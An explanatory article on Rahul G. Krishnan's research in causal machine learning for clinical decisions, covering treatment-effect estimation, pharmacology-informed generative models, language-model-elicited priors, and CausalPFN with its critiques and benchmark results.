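# Rahul G. Krishnan's research on causal machine learning for clinical decisions

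## From predicting outcomes to estimating treatment effects

Rahul G. Krishnan is a computer scientist who develops machine learning methods for medicine. He is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, jointly appointed in Computer Science and in Laboratory Medicine and Pathobiology. He earned his first degree at Toronto, a master's at New York University, and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2020. David Sontag was his doctoral adviser, according to the University of Toronto's *Rahul Krishnan* page. He then spent a year at Microsoft Research New England. According to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR)'s *Rahul G. Krishnan* page, he has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Toronto's Vector Institute since 2021 and a Tier II Canada Research Chair in Computational Medicine since 2023.

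Much of machine learning in medicine uses patients' data to predict outcomes, such as death within a year, under the care doctors currently give. Krishnan's group builds models that do this. It also works on the harder problem of estimating a treatment's effect, for example how much a patient's chance of survival would change if the doctor chose one drug over another.

Both interests go back to his doctoral thesis, *Advances in deep generative modeling for clinical data* (Gopalkrishnan, 2020), which MIT catalogues under the surname Gopalkrishnan. It lists finding new sub-types of a disease and approximating a drug's effect on a patient among the possible uses of electronic health records. The thesis itself is about generative models, which describe how data arise and can be used to simulate new data.

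On his University of Toronto homepage, Krishnan sorts the group's current work into four threads. The first is causal machine learning, which includes CausalPFN, a neural network that learns from simulated datasets how to estimate treatment effects. The second is generative models, such as the group's earlier disease model with pharmacology built into it. The third is large language models, where the group looks for ways to teach a model a new body of medical text quickly, or to use one as a stand-in for expert opinion. The fourth is decision-making in healthcare and biology, which covers methods for medical images, long time series and tables, as well as tools that detect when a deployed model has begun to fail. Only the first thread is specifically about treatment effects. In describing it, Krishnan complains that traditional causal tools "have resisted the bitter lesson", computer scientist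 Rich Sutton's phrase for the observation that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise.

The stated goal of this research is a "learning healthcare system". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series* announcement for one of Krishnan's talks describes a system that would use digitised clinical and biological data to improve care, while also improving the understanding of human and disease biology. In *De-Mystifying Healthcare AI with Rahul Krishnan*, an interview with an investor at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, Krishnan said his lab was already designing risk scores with clinicians at a Toronto hospital network. Hospitals use such scores, which are numbers that warn of a bad outcome, to watch for sepsis or to decide who should get a new liver. He hoped to build software "in the future" that would show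 an oncologist how giving radiation therapy after a relapse changes a patient's risk. The University of Toronto's *Rahul G. Krishnan* profile also describes causal prediction as a later step, using the phrase "eventually causal".

### The public case for causal models

Krishnan has argued in many lectures for moving from predicting outcomes to estimating treatment effects. The 2020 talks on his University of Toronto list are all titled "Deep Markov Models for clinical data". In July 2024 he gave a lecture called "The case for causality in medicine" at a summer school in Oxford, and eight of the eleven talks he lists for 2025 have causality or causal inference in the title.

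One of these was at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Toronto centre for research on technology and society. The University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* calendar lists it for 29 January 2025 under the title "From associational to causal predictions with deep learning". According to the abstract, neural networks can solve increasingly general problems but still predict largely by association, whereas humans regularly reason causally. Krishnan saw this as a reason to study, build and scale networks that reason causally too. A network that predicts by association learns which outcomes tend to go with which inputs. For example, it may learn from hospital records that patients on a certain drug die more often than others. This will help it predict deaths, whether the drug kills people or doctors reserve it for the very ill.

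The comparison with human reasoning is more a motivation than an argument, because people, including doctors, often get causes wrong. That is a large part of why medicine runs randomised trials. The announcement for a talk to alumni in Montréal, part of the University of Toronto's *U of T Where You Are* series, gives an example closer to the real difficulty, which is whether a new medication helped patients recover faster or they were already getting better. Studying only the patients who took the medication can't settle this, because the answer depends on how they would have done without it.

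### Potential outcomes and average effects

Statisticians usually define treatment effects using potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to data from ordinary practice. A potential outcome is the outcome a patient would have under a given treatment, whether or not the patient received it. Let T be 1 if the patient gets a drug and 0 if not. Each patient then has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the drug and Y₀ without it. The records contain only the outcome for the treatment the patient received.

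Since nobody observes both, researchers generally aim at averages. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, define the two that matter most for Krishnan's work. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference between outcomes with and without treatment over a population:

ATE = E[Y₁ − Y₀]

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same difference among patients who share given characteristics x, such as an age or a stage of disease:

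CATE(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x]

E stands for the mean. If Y is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who does not, both quantities are differences in recovery rates. The ATE is the average of the CATE over everyone in the population. The CATE is more useful to a doctor treating one patient, because a drug that helps on average may do little for some kinds of patients.

Confounding can bias an estimate of the ATE that comes from comparing patients who got the drug with patients who did not. Confounding occurs when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, as severity of illness often does in medicine.

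### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Doctors gave a drug mostly to the patients with severe cases.

| Patients | Given the drug | Of these, recovered | Not given the drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
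| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Within each group, the treated patients recovered more often than the untreated, by 20 percentage points among the severe cases and 10 among the mild ones. These two differences are the CATEs. Each group makes up half of the population, so the ATE is their average, 15 points. If the doctors had treated everyone, 700 patients would have recovered (250 severe and 450 mild), compared with 550 if they had treated no one. The drug looks harmful on the bottom row, where 58% of the treated patients recovered against 70% of the untreated, because the treated group consists mainly of severe cases, who recover less often with or without the drug.

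The step from "treated severe patients recovered more often" to "the drug raises recovery by 20 points" depends on two assumptions. Ignorability is the assumption that the recorded characteristics capture all confounding. In the example, it means that among patients of equal severity, the doctors' choice of whom to treat had nothing to do with how those patients would have fared. Positivity is the assumption that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. Had the doctors given the drug to all 500 severe cases, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and the 30% would be missing. Statisticians call the two assumptions together strong ignorability. Under strong ignorability the mean potential outcome for a kind of patient equals a mean that anyone can compute from the records:

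E[Yₜ | X = x] = E[Y | T = t, X = x]

The effect here is identified, meaning that the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine it. Without assumptions it would not be, because, as Balazadeh and colleagues point out, different processes can produce the same observed data and yet have different causal effects. For example, the drug might do nothing for the severe cases. Doctors, judging by eye, might have given it to the 400 sturdier patients, half of whom would have recovered anyway, and withheld it from the 100 frailest, 30% of whom would have recovered. If nobody recorded frailty, the table would be the same, but the true effect in this group would be zero instead of 20 points, and a million more records of the same kind would not reveal it.

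So somebody has to judge whether ignorability is believable, and that takes knowledge of how doctors choose treatments. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on cancer care, recommends drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Its example is the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Age affects survival, and older patients are less likely to get surgery, so age is a confounder and the analysis must adjust for it. A genetic variant that affects survival is not a confounder if doctors did not know about it when they chose. A randomised trial avoids confounding because chance decides who gets which treatment. But single trials are generally too small to measure effects separately for many kinds of patient, which is the main reason to try estimating those effects from hospital records.

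### Who is at risk and whom to treat

A model that predicts recovery from severity in the invented records would estimate a 46% chance for a severe case (230 of 500) and an 82% chance for a mild one (410 of 500). These figures are correct for patients under current care, so they are a sound basis for deciding whom to watch more closely, how many beds to keep free or what to tell a family. Using them this way requires no causal assumption, only that next year's patients and treatment decisions resemble this year's.

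The same figures are no help in deciding who should get the drug. If 45% of the treated severe patients and 50% of the untreated ones recovered, the total would still be 230 of 500 (180 plus 50), or 46%. The predictive model would be unchanged, but the drug would now lower severe patients' recovery rate by 5 points instead of raising it by 20. Adding treatment to the model's inputs does not by itself fix this. A model with treatment but not severity would reproduce the misleading 58% and 70%. A model with both would recover the right effects in the original example, but only because ignorability holds there by construction. In the conference slides for *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh and colleagues note that predictive models normally rely on new cases coming from the same distribution as the training data, and that this fails as soon as the user manually sets the treatment to "yes" or "no" for everyone.

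Doctors who treat by predicted risk alone can therefore do harm, and the usual checks may not reveal it. Suppose the hospital has only 500 doses of the drug a year and gives them to patients with a good outlook, so all the mild cases get it and none of the severe ones do. Recoveries fall from 640 to 600, whereas giving the doses to the severe cases would have produced 650. Yet the model appears to have improved. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who recovers above a random patient who does not, with ties counting half. It rises from about 0.70 to 0.81 because the gap in recovery rates between mild and severe cases has widened.

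van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. Their own example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and then restricts it to those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, although fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy better than slow ones. In the formal version there are two kinds of patient, and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment never makes a good outcome less likely, and the hospital now treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC stays the same or goes up. Where the old policy was to treat everyone, a rise in the AUC means that the patients who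 lost the treatment are doing worse. (The invented hospital had a mixed policy and so falls outside the theorem, but the arithmetic runs the same way.)

They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, it has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for the decision. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 46% of the patients to whom it assigns a 46% chance of recovery do recover. Some loss of accuracy may be what a hospital should hope for, because if a warning leads to effective treatment, the predicted death does not occur.

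Some people conclude from arguments like these that non-causal prediction models may be futile at best and harmful at worst, as one feature article put it. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) replied that this claim was overstated and misleading, since a clinical prediction model is meant to give the probability of an outcome, not to establish what an intervention would change. That seems right about the models, as the 46% and 82% above illustrate. But it is a weaker defence when a hospital ties a treatment to the model's output, as hospitals often do with a threshold.

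van Amsterdam and colleagues, for their part, leave room for ordinary predictive models even there, provided that someone tests the resulting policy. The test they have in mind is a cluster randomised trial, in which some groups of clinicians, chosen at random, get access to the model and others do not, and researchers compare how the patients of each fare. Where such a trial is cheap, they think an ordinary predictive model may be enough to start from. Where it is costly or unethical, they prefer models that estimate the outcome under each treatment. A cluster trial cannot check those estimates directly, because the doctors in it still choose whom to treat, and that choice may be confounded. The most valuable data for the purpose come from trials in which chance assigned the treatment to each patient. Records of ordinary care can serve too, but only if ignorability holds, so researchers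 who use them should also test how far a missing confounder could change the result.

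## Building medical knowledge into generative models

Hospital records often cover few patients with any one disease, and they have gaps because nobody runs every test at every visit. A flexible neural network trained on such data tends to overfit, learning quirks of the patients it has seen and predicting badly for new ones. One remedy is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a model that makes it favour some patterns over others before training. Networks for images, for example, are commonly built to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so they don't have to learn to recognise it separately at every position. In medicine, the assumption might be that a drug's effect builds up and then wears off. Krishnan has worked on models that can include such assumptions since he was a student at New York University.

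### A hidden patient state

In *Deep Kalman Filters*, Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015) described patients' records with a state-space model, which assumes that each patient has a hidden state that changes over time and produces the values doctors measure. Treatments affect laboratory values only by changing this state. The classical Kalman filter uses linear equations, which Krishnan and his co-authors replaced with neural networks.

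Let Xₜ be the laboratory values at time t, Uₜ the treatments, Zₜ the hidden state and B the facts known at the start, such as age and genetics. The model then factorises the probability of a patient's laboratory values as follows:

p(X | U, B) = ∫ ∏ₜ p(Zₜ | Zₜ₋₁, Uₜ₋₁, B) p(Xₜ | Zₜ) dZ

The first factor describes how the state changes from one visit to the next under treatment, and the second describes how the state produces the laboratory values. The integral covers every possible history of the state because nobody observes the state directly. This integral is too hard to compute exactly, so the researchers train a second network to infer the states from the records, and fit the model by maximising a lower bound on the data's log-probability.

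This structure handles missing data well. The laboratory values are independent of one another given the hidden state, so a missing value drops out of the calculation. This is safe only if whether a value is missing carries no information, but in medicine it is often informative. Krishnan and colleagues noted that doctors test people more often when they suspect diabetes, so they added a variable that records whether a test took place.

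Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2016), in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models*, applied a refined version to an insurer's records of 5,000 diabetic patients to estimate what would have happened without anti-diabetic drugs. They inferred each test patient's state up to the first prescription of metformin, the usual first drug. Then they ran the model forward twice, once with the drugs the patient received and once with none. High blood sugar was more common in the runs without drugs.

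This agrees with what doctors know about the drugs, but nobody could check it against the outcomes patients would have had without treatment. Most patients in the data received medication, so the model had few untreated diabetics to learn from. The 2016 paper calls the results "model-based" counterfactuals, and the 2015 paper had already made such results conditional on "a causal interpretation of the model we posit".

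### Drug responses from pharmacology

In the diabetes models a generic network had to learn from scratch how drugs change the state. Hussain, Krishnan and Sontag (2021), in *Neural Pharmacodynamic State Space Modeling*, called this a missed opportunity. (The work predates Krishnan's Toronto post.) They started from the log-cell-kill model of chemotherapy, which assumes that a given dose kills a constant fraction of a tumour's cells, not a constant number:

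S(t) = S(t−1) · (1 + ρ log(K / S(t−1)) − β C(t))

S is the tumour's volume, C the drug's concentration, K the largest volume the tumour can reach, ρ its growth rate and β the drug's strength. If β C(t) is 0.3, the drug removes 30% of the previous volume, whatever the tumour's size. The logarithmic term adds growth, which slows as the tumour nears K.

The equation does not carry over directly to multiple myeloma, the disease they studied. Myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, so there is often no solid tumour to measure, and doctors combine several drugs and follow many laboratory values. Hussain and colleagues therefore applied a similar equation to each coordinate of the hidden state:

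g(Zₜ₋₁) = Zₜ₋₁ · (1 − ρ log(Zₜ₋₁²) − β exp(−δ · lcₜ₋₁))

The equation omits K, which amounts to setting it to 1, and the square allows for negative coordinates. The network learns ρ and δ, and computes β from the drugs the patient is taking. The symbol lc stands for the time since the current treatment plan began, so when δ is positive, the drugs' effect fades the longer the patient stays on the same plan.

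The model has two other candidate response functions. A bounded linear function multiplies each coordinate of the state by a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the drugs and the patient's starting characteristics. A "treatment exponential" function moves away from the starting level along an S-shaped curve after a plan begins, and later moves back along a second one, as happens in a relapse. Hussain and colleagues adapted it from an earlier model of a single blood value, creatinine.

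Nobody knows in advance which function suits a given patient, so the model mixes them using attention, a standard neural network component. It compares the patient's current state with each function's output, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the outputs. The weights can differ between coordinates and change from visit to visit, so the model can represent different responses to the same drug in a very sick patient and one in remission.

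The model gets its timing from two clocks. A global clock counts from the start of treatment, and a local clock restarts with each line of therapy. In myeloma, a line is a planned combination of drugs that oncologists typically keep until it fails or causes side effects. For a patient who spends four periods on the first line, two on the second and three on the third, the local clock reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. A network could in principle learn to count this way on its own, but it would need far more data. When the researchers froze the local clock in a simulation, the model missed both the onset and the persistence of the response.

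### The myeloma test

The real data came from 1,143 patients in a study by the Multiple Myeloma Research Foundation. The data included 16 biomarkers, such as haemoglobin and antibody levels, and 66% of the observations were missing. Hussain and colleagues kept 282 patients for testing and compared five ways of modelling how the state changes.

| How the state changes | Parameters | Error bound (lower is better) | Test patients whom the pharmacological model fitted better |
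|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacological functions | 23,000 | 61.54 | – |
| Mixture of generic networks | 77,000 | 73.44 | 71% |
| Linear function | 7,000 | 74.22 | 80% |
| Single generic network, as in the diabetes work | 51,000 | 79.10 | 76% |
| Attention over the patient's past states | 17,000 | 105.04 | 93% |

The error bound is an upper limit on the negative log-probability that a model assigns to a new patient's records. It is not in laboratory units, so a doctor can't use it to judge how far off a haemoglobin forecast would be. The most informative comparison is with the mixture of generic networks, which replaces the three response functions with networks that contain no pharmacology. The generic mixture did worse than the model with the response functions, despite having over three times as many parameters.

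The researchers also estimated the probabilities by sampling, because a loose bound can make a model look worse than it is. For 158 of the 282 patients, the log-probability of the patient's record was more than 10 units higher under the pharmacological model than under the linear one, which means the record was over 20,000 times as probable. The linear model was better by that margin for 6 patients.

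Most of the gain came from the treatment exponential function, which represents a response that builds up and wears off. Averaged over five splits of the data, the bound fell from 72.0 with the bounded linear function alone to 69.9 after the researchers added log-cell-kill, and to 60.1 after they added treatment exponential. Log-cell-kill, the equation taken most directly from cancer pharmacology, therefore contributed little.

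In simulations, the pharmacological model's advantage depended on the number of patients. With 100 training samples, it reached a bound of 55.34 (lower is better), against 58.57 for the linear model and 69.04 for the single generic network. But Hussain and colleagues had generated these data with the treatment exponential function, which was already built into the model. When they removed that function from the model, the bound rose to 58.39, hardly better than the linear model's. With 1,000 samples, the model did as well without the function as with it, and clearly better than the other models, so it can learn a substitute if it has enough data. In another simulation, with 20,000 samples, the linear model and the generic mixture slightly outperformed the pharmacological model, even though the pharmacological model had generated the data. An inductive bias is meant to make up for missing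 data, so its advantage should shrink as the sample grows.

These results don't show that the model estimates drug effects correctly. Doctors chose treatments by the standard of care, not at random, and the model fits the distribution of biomarkers among patients who received given treatments. Doctors tend to change the line of therapy when the drugs fail, so being on the third line is already a sign that a patient is doing badly. A model that picks this up will forecast better, whatever the third-line drugs do. Entering a different drug and comparing the forecasts gives the drug's effect only if that effect is identified, and a lower error bound is not evidence that it is.

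### A known causal graph

A response function encodes the shape of an effect. Sometimes researchers instead know which variables affect which, and can draw this as a graph. In *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) built such graphs into a neural network by removing connections. The Schwartz Reisman Institute listed the paper as suggested reading for Krishnan's 2025 talk on causal prediction.

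Suppose that a drug lowers blood sugar, that high blood sugar damages the kidneys, and that the drug has no other route to the kidneys. A network that only knows the order of these variables will predict kidney damage from both the drug and blood sugar, and with few patients it may find a direct link that isn't there. Chen and colleagues write the graph as a matrix A of ones and zeros, where a one means that the row's variable may depend directly on the column's. Each layer of the network gets a mask, also made of ones and zeros, that switches off some of its connections. For three layers, the masks must satisfy

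M₃ M₂ M₁ ~ A

where ~ means that the two sides have zeros in the same places. Each entry of the product counts the paths through the network from one input to one output. A zero therefore leaves no path from the drug to the prediction of kidney damage, however the training goes. Many sets of masks meet this condition, and the researchers look for one that keeps as many connections as possible. An exact search is too slow beyond about 20 variables, so they use a fast approximate method that still respects every zero.

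To answer causal questions, they put the masked network inside a normalising flow, a generative model that turns random noise into data and can also run backwards. To simulate an intervention, the user fixes one variable and generates those that depend on it. For a counterfactual about one individual, the flow runs backwards to recover that individual's noise, then forwards with one variable changed. On simulated systems of 5 and 10 variables, their flow had lower errors on both tasks than CAREFL, an earlier flow that uses only the causal order.

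The masked networks also described data more accurately than a baseline that lets each variable depend on every earlier one, most clearly when samples were few. However, the masked flow did about as well as an existing flow that received the same graph by another technique, which suggests that the benefit comes from knowing the graph. Chen and colleagues assume that the graph is correct. In their causal model, they also assume that the noise terms are independent, which rules out unrecorded common causes such as frailty in the earlier example. Their experiments used simulated data and images of handwritten digits, but no patient records.

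### Expert knowledge from language models

An expert may have a view on how much each input should matter even without a graph or a response curve. Bayesian statistics can use such views as a prior, a distribution over a model's unknown weights that the data then update. Interviewing experts takes time and training, so *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) instead uses language models to produce priors for predictive rather than causal models.

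AutoElicit starts from a written description of the task and its inputs. A language model rephrases each of the prompt's two parts ten times, which gives 100 combinations. For each one, the language model returns a mean and a standard deviation for the weight of every input in a linear model. AutoElicit mixes the 100 resulting bell curves for each weight into one prior, then updates the priors with patients' data through ordinary Bayesian inference. The language model receives the names of the inputs but no patient records, and the final model is simple enough for a clinician to inspect.

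The main test concerned urinary tract infections in people with dementia in England. Sensors in their homes recorded activity and sleep, and urine tests supplied labels for 371 days of data from 78 people. With an elicited prior, the model needed about 15 labels to match the peak accuracy of a model with an uninformative prior. The difference in the number of labels converts to 220 fewer days of label collection, but this saving was not tested directly. Capstick and colleagues drew the training labels at random from the whole period instead of training a model on the earliest 15, and the sleep sensor was added only after the study had begun.

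Their dataset was private, which reduces the risk that the language models had memorised it. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models they used, could recite the opening rows of two of the four public datasets. But their main comparison was with an uninformative prior, which is easy to beat when data are scarce. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested priors from newer language models against stronger conventional priors. With 20 training examples from a public diabetes dataset that Capstick and colleagues had also used, a prior from Anthropic's Claude cut the error from 0.972 to 0.846. A conventional prior that assumed nothing about any input, and used the data to set how far the weights could move from zero, reached 0.852.

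Across four benchmarks, the language models' guesses helped clearly on one, helped marginally on two, and raised the average error on the fourth. On 18 other problems, they helped on six and hurt on four. Rephrasing the prompt added little because the errors were almost the same each time (correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Zou and Liu traced much of the shared error to the models' tendency to report how each input relates to the outcome on its own, whereas a weight in a linear model describes an input's contribution with the other inputs held fixed. AutoElicit's published example prompt encourages this mistake by requesting a guess based on "the correlation between each feature and target". The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Using the data to set how much to trust the guesses reduced the harm from wrong ones, measured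 against a standard weak prior, by a factor of about four.

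## Estimating or bounding effects from observational data

Researchers can also express a prior through simulated data, by writing a program that generates datasets instead of stating their beliefs in a formula. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, trained on many such datasets so that it can analyse a new one without retraining. The best-known PFN, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables of data. CausalPFN, which Krishnan's group developed with researchers at Layer 6 AI, estimates treatment effects.

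### How CausalPFN learns

To make a training dataset, the program starts with a table, either a real one from the public repository OpenML or an artificial one. It picks some columns as the patients' characteristics and two more as their mean outcomes with and without treatment. It may add random noise to these means to get the two potential outcomes. A randomly chosen function then turns the characteristics into each patient's probability of treatment, and the program assigns treatment at random with that probability. Finally, it removes the outcome each patient would have had under the other option, which is also missing from real records.

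Ignorability holds in these datasets because treatment depends only on the recorded characteristics and a coin flip. Positivity holds because the program passes the function's output through an S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1.

The transformer receives the whole dataset and a query consisting of one patient's characteristics and a treatment. It outputs a probability distribution, divided into 1,024 bins, for the mean outcome of patients with those characteristics under that treatment. Training raises the probability it assigns to the true mean, which is known because the training data are simulated. After training, the output approximates a Bayesian posterior, with the simulated datasets as the prior. The means of these distributions are used to estimate the CATE and the ATE.

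Balazadeh and colleagues proved that, as a dataset grows, the mean of the exact posterior converges to the true mean potential outcome if and only if the prior is identifiable. A prior is identifiable if, for almost every process the program can simulate, the distribution of the observed data determines the mean potential outcomes. More data can distinguish processes that produce different distributions of observed data, but not processes that produce the same one. If the processes that can't be distinguished from the true one all have the same effect as it, the estimate still converges to that effect. Otherwise, it converges to an average of their effects, weighted by how plausible each process is under the prior.

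In the hospital example, the 20-point gap among severe cases could come from the drug or from unrecorded frailty. A network trained on both kinds of process would estimate an effect between zero and 20 points, however many records it received. CausalPFN has trained only on processes without hidden confounders, so it should estimate 20 points, with less uncertainty as the records accumulate. That estimate can be trusted only if ignorability holds, which Balazadeh and colleagues accept is untestable in practice.

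Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, *Do-PFN*, at the same time, but their simulated data come from many causal structures, including some with unobserved confounders, so the user does not have to assume ignorability. Many effects in such data are not identified. For these, the network should output a wider distribution, and in their simulations it did. Balazadeh and colleagues object that this prior does not guarantee identifiability, and they found that Do-PFN performed worse than CausalPFN.

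### Benchmark results

Benchmarks for treatment effects usually combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes, so that the true effects are known. Balazadeh and colleagues used 310 such datasets: 100 from IHDP, a benchmark built on a study of infants, 10 from the 2016 ACIC data analysis competition, and 200 from LaLonde's data on a job-training programme. CausalPFN had the best average rank for estimating the CATE, at 2.30. The next best, at 3.57, was the T-learner, which fits one outcome model to the treated and another to the untreated. CausalPFN needed no tuning and was not trained on any of the benchmark data.

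CausalPFN's performance varies more across benchmarks than its average rank suggests. On ACIC 2016 its error was 0.92, and five conventional methods had lower errors, the lowest being 0.60. ACIC 2016 supplies only 10 of the 310 datasets, so it barely affects the ranking, whereas LaLonde supplies almost two thirds. For the ATE, CausalPFN's average rank was 4.45, behind the T-learner (4.31) and inverse probability weighting (4.41), which gives more weight to people who received a treatment that was unlikely for them. These gaps are smaller than the standard errors.

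Balazadeh and colleagues also used five real randomised trials, all of marketing campaigns, to test whether the model could find the customers on whom advertising has the most effect. The model's average score was narrowly the best on samples of about 50,000 customers, but it did worse on the full datasets of around a million.

The model's uncertainty estimates are a bigger concern for medicine. When the researchers trained it on one family of mathematical functions and tested it on another, it was severely overconfident, and its intervals contained the true CATE much less often than they should have. To correct for this, they flatten the output distribution by a single factor, called a temperature. True effects are unknown in real data, so they tune the temperature until the intervals contain the observed outcomes as often as they should. This is normally stricter than requiring the intervals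 to contain the true effects, because observed outcomes include random noise that the intervals were not designed to cover. The method removed the overconfidence in their tests, but they did not prove that it will do so in general.

### How the prior can bias the ATE

The main criticism of CausalPFN comes from a paper that Krishnan and Balazadeh co-wrote. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measured how much confounding the simulated training data contain. Their measure is the gap between the ATE and the raw difference between treated and untreated patients:

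Δ = ATE − (E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0])

In the hospital example, the ATE is 15 points and the raw difference is −12, so Δ is 27 points, or 0.56 standard deviations of the outcome. In the data used to train CausalPFN and other PFNs, Δ clusters around zero, probably because the randomly drawn functions for treatment and for outcomes rarely depend on the same characteristics. Training a network on data where raw differences are usually nearly right biases its estimates towards the raw difference. Melnychuk and colleagues call this prior-induced confounding bias.

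This is compatible with the convergence theorem, which implies that the estimate eventually reaches the truth but gives no rate. The width of a correct 95% interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, so 100 times as many patients make it 10 times narrower. If the bias shrinks only fivefold, the interval will miss the truth more often, even though the estimate has improved. Melnychuk and colleagues therefore distinguish general consistency, which CausalPFN can have if its prior is broad enough, from frequentist consistency, which also requires the bias to vanish faster than 1/√n. With some very general priors, the bias may never vanish. The exact size of the bias in a PFN is too hard to compute.

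Their remedy, the one-step posterior correction, compares the model's predictions with the outcomes patients actually had:

corrected ATE = model's ATE + mean of w · (Y − predicted Y)

For a treated patient, w is 1 divided by the probability of treatment for that kind of patient. For an untreated patient, it is −1 divided by the probability of no treatment. Suppose the model predicts that 45% of the 400 treated severe cases recover, but 50% did. Their probability of treatment was 0.8, so each counts 1.25 times. The correction adds 400 × 1.25 × 5 / 500 = 5 points to the estimated effect among severe cases, the same amount by which the model underestimated recovery. The researchers apply the correction to many draws from the posterior, so it adjusts both the estimate and its interval. CausalPFN does not estimate treatment probabilities, so they took these from TabPFN.

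On synthetic data with strong confounding (Δ of about −0.5), the correction often brought the PFNs' uncertainty closer to that of an established frequentist estimator. On 77 ACIC 2016 datasets, it generally helped TabPFN but changed CausalPFN's results little. Melnychuk and colleagues say this is because the confounding in those datasets resembles that in PFNs' training data, and because CausalPFN was trained on both potential outcomes, so its posterior is often well calibrated already. IHDP is also a weak test for the problem, since its Δ is only about −0.02. The correction was limited by TabPFN's inaccurate estimates of treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1 in large samples.

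Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, have since proved that a transformer trained on simulated data can do without such a correction if the prior meets certain smoothness conditions. The bias therefore comes from particular priors and is not inherent in the approach. However, their guarantee holds for most populations, but not all. Extending it to one fixed population, such as a given hospital's patients, may require a number of training datasets that grows exponentially with the complexity of the prior.

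### Independent tests

Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, tested CausalPFN on simulations that reproduce the patterns in two clinical datasets. One concerned chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. The other concerned pancreatic sphincterotomy, a cut made during an endoscopic procedure, and its effect on inflammation of the pancreas. Ignorability and positivity held by construction, so these were favourable conditions. In the sphincterotomy scenario, where the true effect was about 6 points in size, CausalPFN did as follows:

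| Patients per dataset | Average error | Average width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 points | 14.2 points | 76.3% |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 9.1 points | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 6.5 points | 54.3% |

The intervals narrowed while the error did not change, as would happen with a slowly vanishing bias. The error was also about half that of a raw comparison of treated and untreated patients, as if the model had removed only half of the confounding. But bias is not the whole explanation, because only 84% of the intervals contained the true value even after Mourao and colleagues re-centred them to remove the bias. In the chemotherapy scenario with 1,000 patients, 67.6% of the original intervals contained the true value, and 74% did after re-centring.

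TabPFN combined with inverse probability weighting reached 95.2% and 91.1% in the two scenarios at that size, but it took over an hour and a half per dataset, while CausalPFN took about ten seconds. Ordinary logistic regression, used to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, reached 94.5% and 95.4% in about five seconds.

A broader comparison also favoured TabPFN. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 causal systems and varied which variables were available to the estimators. When the confounder was available, the setting CausalPFN was built for, TabPFN combined with a procedure using the same kind of weighted correction as above had the lowest error. TabPFN-based estimators also did best in two of three settings where the confounder was missing but other variables still identified the effect. On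 ACIC 2016, CausalPFN's mean squared error was 3.24, against 1.11 for the best TabPFN-based estimator, but CausalPFN came first on one of the two LaLonde benchmarks. The TabPFN version was newer than CausalPFN, so some of its lead may reflect a better network rather than a better approach.

Jung and colleagues also reversed the direction of the confounder's effect on the outcome while keeping the treatment's effect the same. CausalPFN's estimates still changed considerably. When the researchers hid the confounder and supplied nothing in its place, errors rose sharply for most models.

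### Bounds without ignorability

Suppose the hospital had never recorded severity. Its records would show only that 290 of the 500 treated patients and 350 of the 500 untreated patients recovered. If doctors had treated everyone, the 290 would still have recovered, and so would between 0 and 500 of the others, for a recovery rate between 29% and 79%. If they had treated no one, the rate would have been between 35% and 85%. The ATE is therefore at least 29 − 85 = −56 percentage points and at most 79 − 35 = +44.

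Finding such a range is called partial identification. In the example, the range includes the true value, 15 points, but also zero. Without further assumptions, zero can never be ruled out, because everyone who recovered might have recovered anyway, and the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 points wide. Recording severity would help only with an assumption about how doctors chose whom to treat. Without one, the bounds would be −46 to +54 for severe cases and −66 to +34 for mild ones, which again average to −56 and +44.

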